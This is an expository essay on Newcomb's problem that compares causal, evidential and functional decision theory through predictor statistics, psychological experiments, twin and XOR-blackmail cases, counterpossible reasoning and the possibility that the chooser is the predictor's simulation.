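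The causal decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz denies that his theory recommends buying a box. He explains in *More troublesome sequential choices* that Oesterheld and Conitzer have the buyer evaluate his options using the beliefs he held before he started to deliberate. Schwarz thinks a choice should still look best when you make it. As the buyer leans towards the left-hand box, he becomes more confident that it is empty, and the right-hand box starts to look better. If he leans towards buying nothing, both boxes start to look full. None of the three options is stable, so he should remain undecided. The buyer makes a profit if the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, but if she can, even remaining undecided is unstable. Schwarz still finds it intuitively better to buy nothing than to buy a box, though he could understand the view that no option is then either permissible or forbidden.

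Other causal decision theorists look for a reason to decline to buy. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends causal decision theory in a closely related case, the Frustrater, by appealing to the chooser's dislike of risk. A buyer who sees an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1 might well keep his dollar. However, Oesterheld and Conitzer specify that their buyer is neutral about risk, and Solomon accepts that risk aversion can't solve all of causal decision theory's problems. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer could instead use several sets of probabilities, one on which the left-hand box is probably empty and one on which the right-hand box is, and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Both boxes would then look like bad purchases.

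Oesterheld and Conitzer call their bet "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". It is a problem for a causal decision theorist who uses only the beliefs he started with, but it is a much weaker argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In the bet, each choice is evidence that another would have been better. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever you come to believe about the forecast, and a buyer who judges every option by its worst set of probabilities still takes both. The same reasoning favors keeping your $1,000 when a predictor may already have destroyed your savings. A causal decision theorist could revise his theory to refuse the seller's boxes without changing his mind about either case.

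### Predictors that use only statistics

Some philosophers think Newcomb's problem is too fantastic to teach us much. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of evidential decision theory, says that no one has ever faced it or ever will. But Neal, a statistician, argues that a rich, unscrupulous person could stage it with today's technology, because causal and evidential decision theory recommend different choices once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

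Such a predictor would sort people into categories. It might ask whether each person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. The answers give sixteen categories, and the proportion of one-boxers is bound to vary between them. The traits don't have to influence the choice to help predict it. Height could be useful merely because it is a clue to a person's sex.

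To find out how each category chooses, the predictor can't just ask people what they would do, because their answers may not match their behaviour when the money is real. Neal suggests that it deceive a first group of people. It could bribe witnesses to say it had predicted their choices correctly, tell the group its accuracy is, for example, 70%, and record what they do. If the results don't allow it to predict with 70% accuracy, it tries again with new people and a lower figure. Once it finds a figure it can achieve, it can start making honest predictions.

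In one of Neal's examples, the population is divided into two categories. The larger contains 80% of people, 5% of whom take one box. The smaller contains the other 20%, 55% of whom take one box. If the predictor always forecasts the majority choice in a person's category, it correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, it forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of those in the larger. It then correctly predicts 77% of each group. In an example with three categories, the equivalent figure is 70.7%.

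At 77% accuracy, the evidential calculation gives an expected payoff of $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking both. But this calculation doesn't apply to you if you know that you belong to the larger category and know how the predictor treats its members. In that case, there is a 13.9% chance that your box is full, whichever choice you make. Your choice gives you no further evidence about the forecast, so evidential decision theorists also recommend taking both boxes.

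Neal finds this mistake in a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, who favour taking one box. In the story, a predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, she takes both boxes, and she finds the opaque one empty. She knew that philosophy students usually take both boxes, so she could work out in advance that the opaque box was empty. Leaving the $1,000 behind would have gained her nothing, though the story seems to present her as foolish for taking it.

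A predictor that wants to stage a proper Newcomb's problem must therefore keep its categories secret, or use traits that people don't know they have, such as gene variants. Even then, you might doubt that its overall accuracy applies to you. Neal calculates what people should believe if they know their own category but have no idea how its members choose. Suppose that the predictor is right 70% of the time overall and uses two categories, with 80% and 20% of the population. Someone in the smaller category should put the predictor's accuracy in her own case at about 63%. If nothing she knows distinguishes her category from the other, she should stay at 70%. She may also have private reasons to think herself unusual, such as an ingenious argument for two boxes that she thought of while deliberating. Neal admits that nobody can guarantee that real participants will ignore such reasons, but he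 needs only a case that we can easily imagine happening.

He thinks you should take both boxes in such a case, and his example with 77% accuracy helps show why. Within each category, the forecast has no connection with what you choose, so a − b is zero for anyone who knows their category. In the whole population, a − b is 0.54, because 73% of one-boxers belong to the smaller category and only 11% of two-boxers do. Taking one box is evidence that you belong to the smaller category, but it can't cause you to belong to it.

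Neal's argument for this conclusion starts with the case of Susan, who enjoys smoking. She believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that smokers get cancer more often only because a lesion causes both the cancer and the habit. Nearly everyone agrees with causal decision theorists that she should smoke. If she were dying of cancer and a healthy non-smoker asked her, "If you're so smart, why are you dying?", she could fairly answer that she had the lesion through no fault of her own.

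Evidential decision theorists usually explain her choice with the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, Susan already has evidence that she has it once she notices the desire. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so she may as well enjoy it. Neal changes the story to block this defence. In his version, everyone wants to smoke equally and has the same beliefs. The lesion affects only which rule people use to decide, and people with it tend to use rules that lead them to smoke. Susan's decision is now itself evidence that she has the lesion. Neal thinks she should still smoke.

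The next step is a version of Newcomb's problem with the same forecast for everybody. Suppose you know that either 70% or 30% of people take one box, and you think the two equally likely. The predictor knows which is true, and puts the million in every opaque box if most people take one box, but leaves them all empty otherwise. If you regard yourself as typical, taking one box should raise your probability that most people take one box from 50% to 70%. The evidential calculation then gives an expected value of $700,000 for taking one box and $301,000 for taking both. Yet the predictor knows nothing about you specifically, and your choice won't change how other people choose. Neal hopes this makes it clear that you should take the extra $1,000, and that you will then say the same about a predictor with many categories.

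Neal acknowledges that these steps rest on intuition, and a determined evidential decision theorist could take one box at every step and tell Susan not to smoke in the altered story. But someone who would smoke in that story and take one box from a statistical predictor needs to explain how the cases differ. One possible difference is that a predictor may reason about you instead of looking up your category, which is the distinction Yudkowsky and Soares use in functional decision theory. Neal recommends taking one box when the predictor simulates your thoughts, which he thinks is the only way to predict people almost perfectly.

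### What people choose

In an experiment published in 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem. The participants had just played several dozen rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They then read that a program developed at MIT had analysed their earlier choices and predicted their next one. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or none. Supposedly, 92% of those who took only Box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes.

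The formula gives a − b = 0.75, and 0.75 × 250 is 187.5 points, far more than the 20 points in Box A. Of the 40 participants, 65% took only Box B and 35% took both.

Shafir and Tversky found that some people cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when they didn't know the other player's move, but defected when they knew it, whichever move it was. They suspected that something similar happens in Newcomb's problem. A person who would take both boxes whether she knew Box B was full or knew it was empty may take only Box B when she doesn't know. They called this "quasi-magical" thinking, in which people act as if they could affect an outcome that is already settled, without really believing that they can. An evidential decision theorist would object that these people were responding to good evidence about what was in the box.

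Neal doubts that the experiment is a good test of Newcomb's problem. The MIT program didn't exist. The points were worth about a dollar, and the session took about 40 minutes, including dozens of earlier questions, so few participants can have thought about the choice for long. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. But they chose the rule using data from the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse with new ones.

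Philosophers are more inclined to take both boxes than Gardner's readers, who preferred one box by more than two to one. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both, 31.2% favoured taking one, and the rest favoured neither. Robert Stalnaker recalled that when he first met the problem, he thought it obvious that you should take both. He assumed that almost everybody would, and that a predictor could be right 90% of the time just by predicting that everyone would take both.

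A more recent online experiment tested whether people behave differently when they think an AI has predicted their choice. All 200 participants could take Box B alone or take it along with a guaranteed $1. The researchers told half of them that an AI had predicted their choice and that its prediction determined what was in the box, and told the other half that a random wheel determined it, with the same possible payoffs. Both theories favour taking the dollar in the wheel condition, because a random wheel doesn't track anyone's choice. In the AI condition, 41 of 100 people left the dollar behind, a higher rate than in the wheel condition.

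So merely mentioning a predictor can lead people to give up guaranteed money. Some of the 41 may have treated their choice as evidence about Box B, and others may have felt that an AI that had predicted them would somehow catch them out. Even if we knew how each of them had reasoned, we couldn't tell whether the reasoning was good by counting their choices.

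## Can your choice and the being's model of it count as one decision?

Functional decision theorists think it matters how a predictor arrives at its forecast, even if one that looks up your category is right as often as one that works through your reasoning. If the predictor works through your reasoning, they think its forecast and your choice are two results of the same calculation, so it makes no sense to imagine one changing without the other.

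### One calculation in two places

Two calculators can both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 without sharing a design or a history, because both compute the same function. Even calculators built by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently would agree with ours. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it. You and a predictor with an accurate model of you also depend on the same function in this sense, even if the predictor isn't a copy of you.

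Yudkowsky and Soares use another example to separate this relation from coincidence. A scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator shows. If it had shown a different number, she would have written that instead, so what she writes depends on the calculator. They treat this ordinary causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Her calculator is pink and so, by chance, is one in Tokyo. If she had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so its color doesn't depend on the color of hers.

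Errors weaken the dependence without removing it. A cosmic ray might cause an error in one of the calculators, and a predictor's model might leave out something that affects your choice. But if you have seen one result, you can still be fairly sure of the other.

Suppose you and a psychological twin sit in separate rooms. You have the same information and reason about it the same way, but you can't communicate. Each of you can cooperate or defect, and you receive the following sums.

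| | Your twin cooperates | Your twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with your twin's cooperation in place of the full box. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A causal decision theorist defects, because she gets $1,000 more that way whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons identically, so they get $1,000 each. An evidential decision theorist cooperates, because her own cooperation is good evidence that her twin will cooperate.

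A functional decision theorist also cooperates, but she decides by asking how the line of reasoning that she and her twin are both following should end. If it ends in cooperation, they both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000, while if it ends in defection, they both defect and she gets $1,000.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe this as a kind of control. You control your own algorithm's output, and your twin runs the same algorithm or a close approximation, so you also control her algorithm's output. In *Notes on can you control the past*, Soares is more careful about who has this control. He doesn't think he personally can affect the past. The predictor examined an instance of his decision procedure, not the whole person, and the procedure accounts for the full box.

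A causal decision theorist can agree that the twins will do the same thing and still deny that either controls the other. She can move her own hand but not her twin's, which is in another room. She thinks she is choosing a single physical act, whereas a functional decision theorist thinks she is choosing the output of a function, wherever that output occurs.

### Setting the output

The functional decision theorist's calculation has four steps:

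1. Treat your way of deciding as a function that takes your beliefs, your goals and what you have observed, and produces an act.
2. For each act you could choose, suppose that the function produces it.
3. Change everything that depends on the function to match, including any copies or accurate models of you and whatever they cause. Leave everything else alone.
4. Work out the expected utility in each case, and choose the act for which it is highest.

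Causal decision theorists choose the act a with the highest expected utility, E(U | do(A = a)), where "do" marks an intervention on the act alone. Functional decision theorists choose the act a with the highest E(U | do(F = a)), where F is the output of the decision function in your situation.

In Newcomb's problem, setting the output to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "both" makes the box 1% likely to be full. The expected amounts are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as in the evidential calculation.

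Someone who has worked this out can be 99% sure that the opaque box is full, but she still doesn't take the other box as well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she would have to consider taking both boxes in the same way as before, by supposing that her function produces "both". If it did, the predictor would probably have forecast that and left the opaque box empty.

They also reject the argument that taking both boxes dominates taking one, because it holds the forecast fixed while the choice changes. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. In their view, every way of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't settle which way is right. This applies equally to the version that favours their own theory.

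An adapted version of the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus shows what can go wrong when you hold a forecast fixed. Death predicts perfectly and has already written down where he will look for the man tomorrow. The man values his life at $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo would cost him $1,000. A functional decision theorist concludes that Death will be wherever he goes, so he stays and saves the $1,000. A causal decision theorist holds Death's forecast fixed when he compares the two cities, so he has no stable plan. The more he expects to stay, the more he wants to flee, and vice versa.

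Suppose someone offers him, for $1, a truly random coin whose outcome Death can't foresee. If he chooses his city by flipping it, he has a 50% chance of survival. The causal decision theorist turns it down because he treats Death's location as fixed, so at least one city already seems to offer him a 50% chance or better. Yet he knows that Death will find him if he chooses without the coin.

### The lesion and the letter

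Evidential and functional decision theorists choose alike in both Newcomb's problem and the twin case, so neither case shows what subjunctive dependence adds to correlation. They are supposed to choose differently in the smoking lesion case, where Susan thinks that a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to her and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time.

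An evidential decision theorist who takes the correlation at face value doesn't smoke, but a functional decision theorist does, because the lesion doesn't contain a model of her or compute what she will decide. The output of her decision function therefore affects whether she smokes but not her chance of cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even a causal decision theorist would treat the two problems differently if she could bind herself in advance. Before the forecast, she would commit to taking one box, but she would refuse to commit to never smoking, because that wouldn't protect her from cancer. However, she can explain this difference without subjunctive dependence, because a commitment made before the forecast is an ordinary cause of it.

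Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think the smoking lesion is so confused that philosophers should stop using it. It requires people not to know their own desires. And if everyone in the population were an evidential decision theorist, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation to worry about. They and Soares and Levinstein prefer a case called XOR blackmail, from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two".)

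You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what you would do if you received a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

- You have no termites, and you will pay.
- You have termites, and you will not pay.

The letter explains this rule. You receive it, and you know that the predictor is never wrong. Should you pay?

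Let p be the probability of termites before any letter arrives.

| | Termites (probability p) | No termites (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| You would pay | No letter; you lose $1,000,000 | Letter; you lose $1,000 |
| You would refuse | Letter; you lose $1,000,000 | No letter; you lose nothing |

If the chance of termites is p, people who would pay lose p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 on average, and people who would refuse lose p × $1,000,000. When p is 10%, payers lose $100,900 and refusers lose $100,000. Termites are equally common in both groups, but payers also hand over $1,000 whenever their houses have no termites.

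An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays. If she pays, she can be certain that she has no termites, so she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, she can be certain that she has them, and she loses $1,000,000. She is right about the evidence, since everyone who receives the letter and pays has no termites. But that is only because the predictor doesn't write to payers whose houses are infested. The tickle defence doesn't change her decision, because her evidence comes from the rule for sending the letter and not from her own desires.

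Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse to pay. They agree that paying can't get rid of termites, but disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose someone has received the letter and refused to pay, and her house is infested. On the causal view, if she had paid, she would still have the letter and the termites and would be $1,000 poorer, so the infallible predictor would have been wrong. On the functional view, if her procedure had led her to pay, she would have had termites but no letter.

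Despite its name, the case doesn't involve a threat. The predictor does nothing to the house, and its existence doesn't affect whether the homeowner has termites. The case shows that a perfect correlation can still give you no reason to pay.

### Which arrows each theory keeps

Causal graphs make it easier to see where the theories part. In an ordinary causal graph, each thing that can vary has a node, and arrows lead from it to whatever it directly influences. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add a second layer of nodes for the mechanisms behind the first. Behind your choice is your decision rule, and behind the forecast is the predictor's method of forecasting. In Newcomb's problem the predictor's method responds to your rule, so two routes lead from your rule to your payoff:

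- your rule → your choice → your payoff
- your rule → the predictor's method → the forecast → your payoff

In the causal graph, no arrow leads from your choice to the being's forecast. The theories differ in which node of the graph you act on and what you do to it.

| Theory | What you do in the graph | Does the forecast change? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Learn your choice, and reason back from it to your rule and forward again to the forecast | Yes |
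| Causal | Set your choice, and cut the arrow that leads into it from your rule | No |
| Functional | Set your rule, and keep every arrow that leads out of it | Yes |

In the twin case, suppose you and your twin are programs compiled from identical source code, and your rule is the compiled program. If you read the graph physically, the source code is a common cause of your rule and your twin's. Changing your own compiled program doesn't change your twin's, so you should still defect. You should cooperate only if "changing your rule" means changing how that source code compiles everywhere, so that an arrow leads from your rule to your twin's. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical notion of causation, in contrast to the physical one.

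In Newcomb's problem, you can justify taking one box without treating your choice and the predictor's model of it as one decision. If the predictor examined you, your decision rule physically influenced its forecast, so someone who chooses between rules using an ordinary causal graph will take one box. A traditional causal decision theorist will object that the predictor examined her before she chose, so she can no longer change the rule it saw. Still, the theory has to assume less here than in the case of a twin who came to think like you independently, where you must believe that one physical system can depend on another even though neither has influenced the other.

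The graphs also show a second difference between functional decision theorists and the other two. Functional decision theorists choose a rule without first updating on what they have observed. MacDermott and colleagues call this being updateless, and an evidential decision theorist could be updateless too. Before any letter came, she would ask which policy for answering letters would be the best news, so in the termite case she would compare the two averages and refuse to pay.

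The letter counts against ordinary evidential decision theory. You can repair the theory by replacing evidence with subjunctive dependence, which gives functional decision theory, or by keeping evidence but judging policies by what you knew before the letter arrived, which gives updateless evidential decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues think the updateless theory is probably an adequate substitute for the functional one. As far as they can tell, the two theories give different answers only on problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

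Neal's version of the smoking case might distinguish updateless evidential decision theory from functional decision theory more clearly, because the lesion affects people's decision rule. An updateless evidential decision theorist would treat her own rule as evidence about whether she has the lesion, so she would not smoke, while a functional decision theorist would. But Neal admits that only intuition favours smoking in this case.

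### Supposing the impossible

When a functional decision theorist considers an act she won't choose, she has to suppose that her decision function produces it. But a function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If hers gives "one box" for the facts in front of her, it does so as necessarily as 6288 and 1048 make 7336. She is therefore asking what would follow from a mathematical falsehood, which philosophers call a counterpossible conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to evaluate these conditionals, and they call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

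MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, sees a more basic difficulty. He tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Either all of mathematics is different there, and so are the laws of nature, or the falsehood leads to a contradiction, from which everything follows. He doesn't imagine a world much like ours in which the opaque box is empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people already reason well about suppositions that may be impossible. Mathematicians work out what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably impossible. They add that a functional decision theorist needs to work out only how a predictor's forecast would change if her procedure gave another answer. The comparison with mathematicians is less helpful for someone who has finished deliberating. A mathematician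 can take both possibilities seriously because she doesn't know which is true, but a functional decision theorist who knows her own theory well may already know which choice it requires.

She might avoid the impossible supposition. Schwarz asks why she shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is possible because there could be such agents. Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "My decision algorithm" can mean the particular function I actually use, whose output could not have been different. It can also mean whatever function I use, and I could have used another one. Kocurek thinks the second meaning suits most people better, since they don't know which function describes their decisions.

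He argues that this reading probably still gives the functional theorist's answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the Damascus story, because if you had used a different procedure, the predictor would have examined a different procedure. The twin case is harder. If your twin came to reason as you do independently, it is unclear why her procedure would have been different if yours had been. You would probably not have been twins. The possible supposition works best where your procedure has influenced the predictor, which is also where the logical notion of causation was unnecessary.

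Some agents can't use this way out because they know which function they use. Kocurek mentions a person who has learned it from brain scans, a decision theorist who is certain that she would follow her theory whatever it recommended, and an artificial agent with access to its own source code. He thinks the problem is solvable for them. One technical worry is that impossible suppositions break the rules of probability. If you suppose that a statement and its denial are both true, each seems to get probability 1, but their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek responds by distinguishing the agent's word "not" from the theorist's. Within the supposition, the agent's "not" may behave oddly, but the theorist's still obeys the usual rules. An agent can then explore an impossible supposition by reinterpreting her own terms. Kocurek concedes that he has no general account of which reinterpretations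 are reasonable.

Another question is how anyone could discover what depends on what. To apply evidential decision theory, you can watch people like you and record how they fare. For causal decision theory, you can in principle run an experiment that assigns acts at random, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments. MacDermott and colleagues don't know of any equivalent for functional decision theory, even in principle. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, replies in his comments on MacAskill's critique that causal decision theorists also take a causal structure as given. He suggests that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might learn more easily that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers. That may be true, but the robot would have learned only that the two always act alike, which a causal decision theorist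 already accepts.

### Who is running the same algorithm?

Even a full theory of counterpossibles would not settle which things in the world compute your decision function. MacAskill illustrates the problem with a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that its answers have a minus sign whenever ours don't, and vice versa. It may work out each sum and then reverse the sign, or it may do exactly what ours does, in a country where people write positive numbers with a minus sign. MacAskill thinks that there are only two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret them.

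If which algorithm a physical process runs depends on interpretation, so does whether a predictor ran yours, and functional decision theorists can't say how many boxes to take until someone chooses an interpretation. A generous interpretation may count too many things as running your algorithm. On most accounts of computation, a complicated physical process runs many algorithms at once, so part of the US economy might happen to match your decision function. You would then have to imagine the economy changing along with your choice of boxes.

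Demski answers that many people hold other views that require facts about computation. For example, anyone who thinks suffering depends on what a brain computes must accept that there is a fact about what it computes. This shifts some of the burden of proof, but it won't persuade someone who also doubts that view of the mind.

MacAskill also objects that most predictors don't run your algorithm under any natural interpretation. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and English people both, and the predictor might ask only where you come from. Or it might have painted the transparent box your favourite colour, knowing you will struggle to leave it behind. A functional decision theorist would apparently take both boxes from these predictors. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the theory's appeal, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.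 Neal, however, thinks the method matters.

MacAskill also objects that you could turn a lesion into a predictor by many small changes, and at some point a tiny one would switch the recommendation from two boxes to one. Demski replies that any theory that compares expected utilities has such switching points. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change can reverse the advice. But when two acts are nearly equal in value, it hardly matters which you choose. In MacAskill's series, the recommendation switches while $1,000,000 is at stake, unless dependence comes in degrees and fades gradually as the predictor becomes cruder.

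### A correspondence you can build, check and use

In 2026, a defender of functional decision theory proposed a pragmatic version that leaves these questions about algorithms unanswered. In this version, you ask whether you can find a correspondence between two systems, rather than whether they really run the same algorithm. A correspondence is a way of relabelling the inputs and outputs of one system so that it always gives the same answers as the other. Our calculator and the foreign one correspond because you only have to add or remove a minus sign, whatever the foreign manufacturer meant by it.

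The pragmatic agent first works out what a causal decision theorist would do and how much that is worth. She then looks for processes elsewhere that probably correspond to her own way of deciding. For each one, she finds the choice that would be best if the other process changed along with hers, allowing for the chance that she is wrong about the correspondence. She makes such a choice if it is worth more than the causal decision theorist's choice, which she otherwise follows.

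For example, suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the predictor has simulated her perfectly, and that otherwise the opaque box is empty whatever she does. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, and taking both gets her $1,000, so she takes one box.

The correspondence needs to cover only the part of her reasoning that matters. Two sorting programs may work differently and still produce the same list. To check a correspondence, she can give both processes many different inputs and look for one that produces different outputs. If someone claims to predict her choices, she can examine the predictor's track record and ask for randomised trials, in case the predictor is reading a gene rather than modelling her reasoning.

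This gives clear answers in the disputed cases. She cooperates with an exact copy of herself, and she takes one box when the predictor simulates her. She smokes, and she takes both boxes when the predictor tests for a gene or asks about nationality. She ignores the US economy because nobody has found a usable correspondence between it and her decisions. The switching points don't trouble her, because she expects the advice to change wherever a usable correspondence appears.

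The pragmatic reply handles the foreign calculator well, but it doesn't resolve the older dispute. Whenever the pragmatic agent evaluates a correspondence, she assumes that she should imagine the simulator's forecast changing with her choice. A causal decision theorist rejects that assumption, even if she builds the same correspondence, checks it thoroughly and agrees that the forecast will match her choice.

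It is also hard to test whether a predictor models your reasoning. You can never watch a forecast change in response to your choice, because the forecast came first. Comparing people who choose differently won't distinguish a simulation from a good gene test, because both would show the same pattern. If an experimenter assigns people's choices at random, their reasoning no longer determines what they do, and even a perfect simulator of that reasoning will seem to fail. A better test would be to teach people a new way of deciding before the predictor examines them, and see whether its forecasts change to match. But you can't do this with a predictor that has made a single forecast about you and can't be reached, because the test requires repeated access.

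The pragmatic agent is also supposed to ignore a correspondence if someone is using it to extort money from her. But suppose a predictor destroys the savings of people it expects to keep their $1,000. The differences between the payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and her procedure doesn't require her to consider why the predictor behaves as it does. She would need another rule for when to ignore a profitable correspondence.

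Finally, a simulator's forecast matches the agent's choice only if she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one. An agent clever enough to tell reliably would do best to take one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality. The simulation would then lead the predictor to fill the opaque box, and the real person would leave with $1,001,000.

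## Could you be the model?

So far, we have assumed that you are outside the predictor and that it has already filled the boxes. But if it made its forecast by simulating your reasoning, the simulated person may have seen what looked like the same boxes and thought the same thoughts. You might be that simulated person. In that case, the predictor hasn't made its forecast yet, and your choice will help cause it. So even a causal decision theorist may have a reason to take only the opaque box.

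In *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online essay, the predictor first scans a person, builds a conscious simulation of her and shows the simulation a pretend version of the problem. The simulation chooses, and the predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty depending on that choice. The predictor then invites the real person to choose. Every cause comes before its effect. The only unusual feature is that neither chooser knows whether she is the real person or the simulation. A reader of the essay pointed out that milder forms of this ignorance are common. For example, you may know that you are descended from a famous person without knowing whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

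Functional decision theorists reach the same choice by a different argument, because they think your decision procedure determines both the forecast and the act. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that on the simulation argument you influence either the forecast or the act, but not both.

### What the choice is worth

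Suppose the simulation cares about the real person's money as much as the real person does. Neal works out what the real person ends up with in each case.

| | You are real; the simulation took one box | You are real; the simulation took both | You are the simulation; the real person will take one box | You are the simulation; the real person will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
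| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes no longer dominates, because it is better only if you are real. Let s be your credence, or degree of belief, that you are the simulation. Taking one box is better when

s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

which is true whenever s is greater than 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If there is one simulation and you think you are equally likely to be either chooser, s is ½ and one box is better by $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. The same sum favours paying in the harmful version, where a simulation that hands over its pretend $1,000 protects the real person's savings.

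An evidential decision theorist also takes one box, but she calculates that its advantage is nearly $999,000 if the predictor is nearly perfect. Neal explains that the causal figure is half as large because it counts the effect of only one of the two choosers' decisions.

You don't need to be sure that the predictor simulated anyone. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the box at random, with even odds. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates you and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. This makes it 75% accurate. Philosophers disagree about how confident you should be that you are the simulation. "Halfers" keep the chance of tails at 50% and split it equally between the real chooser and the simulated one, so s is 25%. "Thirders" count one possible chooser for heads and two for tails, and give each the same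 probability, so s is about 33%. Both figures are far above the required 0.1% or so. By the halfers' method, even someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that the predictor ran a conscious simulation has an s of 0.5%, about five times what she needs.

### Does accurate prediction require a copy of you?

In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a reliable predictor must contain a copy of you. You could let your choice depend on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, so anyone who can reliably foresee the choice must be able to foresee everything else about you that it might depend on. Aaronson calls the prediction "you-complete", by analogy with "complete" problems in computer science, which are the hardest in their class. He repeated the argument in *The Ghost in the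 Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where he said it was the only justification for taking one box that made sense to him.

He thought in 2005 that the idea might be new. Another blogger published a version a month later, and Neal discussed it in a 2006 paper. David Lewis had come close in 1979, when he wrote that the best way to predict his choice would be to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and watch what it did. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others could describe such a replica without asking how they knew they weren't the replica.

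Aaronson's readers doubted that the predictor needed so much. One said that it has to foresee only one choice, and a small part of the brain might be enough for that. Aaronson replied that you could still make that choice depend on any memory or feeling you liked. But few people do, and another reader doubted that anyone with limited powers of thought could draw on all of their experience. The first reader also pointed out that the argument could undermine itself. If it became famous and everyone accepted it, a predictor would only need to check whether you had heard of the argument. The predictor could then forecast that almost everybody would take one box, without simulating anyone, and you would do better to take both.

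Neal's case for simulation starts from the accuracy of the forecasts. A predictor can do fairly well by sorting people into categories, and better with more categories, but he doesn't think this method could be right 99.99% of the time. Every brain is different, so past cases are a poor guide to the finer details of a new one. And some people's choices will depend on whether they recall a particular memory, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee those choices, the predictor would have to simulate the person's brain and the room around them, faster than real time, before the person starts to deliberate.

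Nobody can do this today, and perhaps nobody ever will. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person's physical state, but a rougher copy might be good enough if thinking depends only on the brain's larger-scale features. Neal suspects that a rough copy would choose differently from the original fairly often. A predictor could exactly duplicate a program running on an ordinary computer, but Neal leaves open whether the right choice for such a program would also be right for a human.

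If he is right, even causal decision theory recommends taking one box from an almost perfect predictor, so the common feeling that you should do so is no evidence against the theory. But his argument requires that many people's choices are hard to predict. If nearly everyone had made up their mind about Newcomb's problem years ago, a predictor that read their old emails might do almost as well as one that simulated their brains.

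### Three simulations

A predictor with unreliable simulations may run several. Neal considers one that runs three and forecasts whatever at least two of them choose. You then have a one in four chance of being the real person. If you are a simulation, your choice matters only when the other two disagree. If you are certain that everyone else will take one box, you can't change the forecast, so you should take both boxes in case you are real. But the others can reason the same way, and if they all take both, the opaque box will be empty.

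Neal's solution is to choose at random. If everyone takes one box with probability p, the other two simulations disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Taking one box instead of two is therefore worth

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000.

This is zero when p is about 0.99983, so at that value you have no reason to regret either result of your random choice. This value of p is also best for the real person, who can expect eight cents more than the $1,000,000 he would get if everyone always took one box.

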